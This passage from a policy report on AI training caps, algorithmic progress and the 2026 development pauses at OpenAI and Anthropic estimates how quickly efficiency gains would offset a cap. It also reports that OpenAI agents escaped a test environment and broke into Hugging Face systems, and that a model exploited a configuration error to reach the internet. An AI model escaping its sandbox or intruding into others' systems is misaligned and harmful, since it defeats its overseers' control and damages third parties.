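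A limit in one country would gain less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American ones, so slower American progress would slow them down too.

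### How long better methods would take to cancel the cap

Suppose the coalition enforces the cap on training runs but doesn't restrict research. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the cap. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap catches up after ln 500 / ln 3, or about 5.7, years. If efficiency at a fixed run size doubles only every 13 months, catching up takes nine doublings, or about 9.7 years.

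Both results assume that efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate and that the gains hold in runs as large as the cap allows. The calculation covers only the time needed to match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that uses today's methods. A model trained that way isn't superintelligent, so reaching superintelligence under the cap would take longer unless other improvements made up the difference.

The 13-month figure may overstate how quickly future methods will improve, because most of the gain behind it came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Developers above and below the cap already use transformers, so that gain can't help close the gap. Without it, the 155-fold improvement shrinks to about 2.6-fold in eight years, and catching up at that pace would take about half a century. That pace is probably too slow, since efficiency in the NanoGPT speedrun has grown about 1.6-fold a year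 since 2019, after the transformer was invented. At that rate, catching up would take about 13 years.

AI could shorten all of these times. The next table shows what happens if it makes the search for methods two or six times as fast.

| Growth in efficiency | No speed-up | Twice as fast | Six times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples every year | 5.7 years | 2.8 years | 11 months |
| Doubles every 13 months | 9.7 years | 4.9 years | 19 months |
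| Grows 1.6-fold a year | 13.2 years | 6.6 years | 26 months |

A cap on the size of training runs doesn't reduce the number of chips, so a company that can't do a large run can use its chips for more experiments. OpenAI could do about 7,000 runs a year of 10²⁴ FLOP each on its 870,000 research chips. If experiments of that size are informative enough, a cap that doesn't also restrict research could even speed up discovery.

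### Forethought's two conclusions

Forethought draws two policy conclusions from the evidence that many gains grow with the size of the run. First, a cap on training runs alone would work better than people thought. If much of the apparent threefold yearly progress happened only because runs were growing, methods will improve more slowly under a cap, and governments have less need to ban research.

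This weakens Scher and colleagues' first reason but not the other two, because a sudden jump or a new approach could undermine a cap even if ordinary progress were slow. The evidence covers only pretraining.

Forethought also concludes that governments would find it harder than people thought to hold back algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing. It argues that larger runs make good methods easier to notice and may open up new ones, the same reasons it gives for thinking an intelligence explosion more likely.

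Forethought criticises *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe its main proposal, Plan A, as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development. Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The project's forecasters give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

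According to Forethought, Plan A would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Runs would grow about 4.6-fold a year, almost as fast as in recent years. If a method's gain grew with compute as fast as the transformer's gain over the LSTM, this millionfold increase in compute would make the gain about 100 times as large, and the method would be very hard to hide or ignore.

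The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have answered this argument directly. In the online discussion *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter suggested that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on compute, and so agreed with Plan A's low estimate of the danger from small laboratories. Someone replied that Plan A includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Forethought already accepts this but doubts that the attempts would succeed.

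The group's immediate advice has since become stricter. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate either Plan A or the agreement with the 10²⁴ FLOP cap. A pause on all research would also stop small experiments, so its success would depend less on whether discoveries need large runs.

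### What happened when companies paused

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments.

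On 7 August, OpenAI imposed stricter security on Astra because the model might be able to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the number of GPUs used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs counted, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

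So the chips moved to work that the restrictions still allowed, as they probably would under a cap. In the same month, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its compute supply had also grown, and neither figure measures how much the extra work contributed to progress.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found several ways out, which the company then blocked. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI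 stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI expects to need more pauses.

Nobody has published a measurement of how much the pauses delayed new models. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but not by how long. Outsiders can't work out the length of the delay because the company hadn't announced a release date beforehand, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra came out on 3 September. OpenAI then held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety requirements. By 17 November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

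These pauses are a poor test of a long-term cap because they lasted days or weeks, and because OpenAI chose what to stop based on security risk rather than the size of the run.

Anthropic later postponed a large run. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Smaller-scale research continued, and he expected it to make up for some but not all of the delay, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). If he is right, Anthropic can't fully replace the large run with small experiments, at least for now. But *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing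 models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Limiting speed or ability instead of size

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants laws to limit its speed. One of his proposals is a waiting period before a new frontier model may help build more capable ones. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

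A waiting period matters most if progress needs many generations of AI. In the earlier invented example, the fastest plan used four runs and took about 21 months. A 14-day wait after every run except the last would raise that to at most 22 months. With a 90-day wait, the fastest plan would use three runs and take at most 27 months. The actual delays would be shorter because older models could continue the research during each wait. A company that needed only one large run would lose no time, since its new model wouldn't have to build a successor.

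According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to limit capability directly by agreeing on a level that no model may exceed until they can monitor AI better. One measure he suggests is how well a model predicts text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones and isn't proposing that range as the limit.

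A limit on pretraining loss wouldn't weaken as pretraining methods improved, because training would have to stop at the same loss even if it took less compute to get there. This could matter soon, since Pachocki expects AI to help find better pretraining methods as early as 2027. But post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, and companies measure loss on different data. Pachocki therefore wants companies to combine several measures and agree on common tests.
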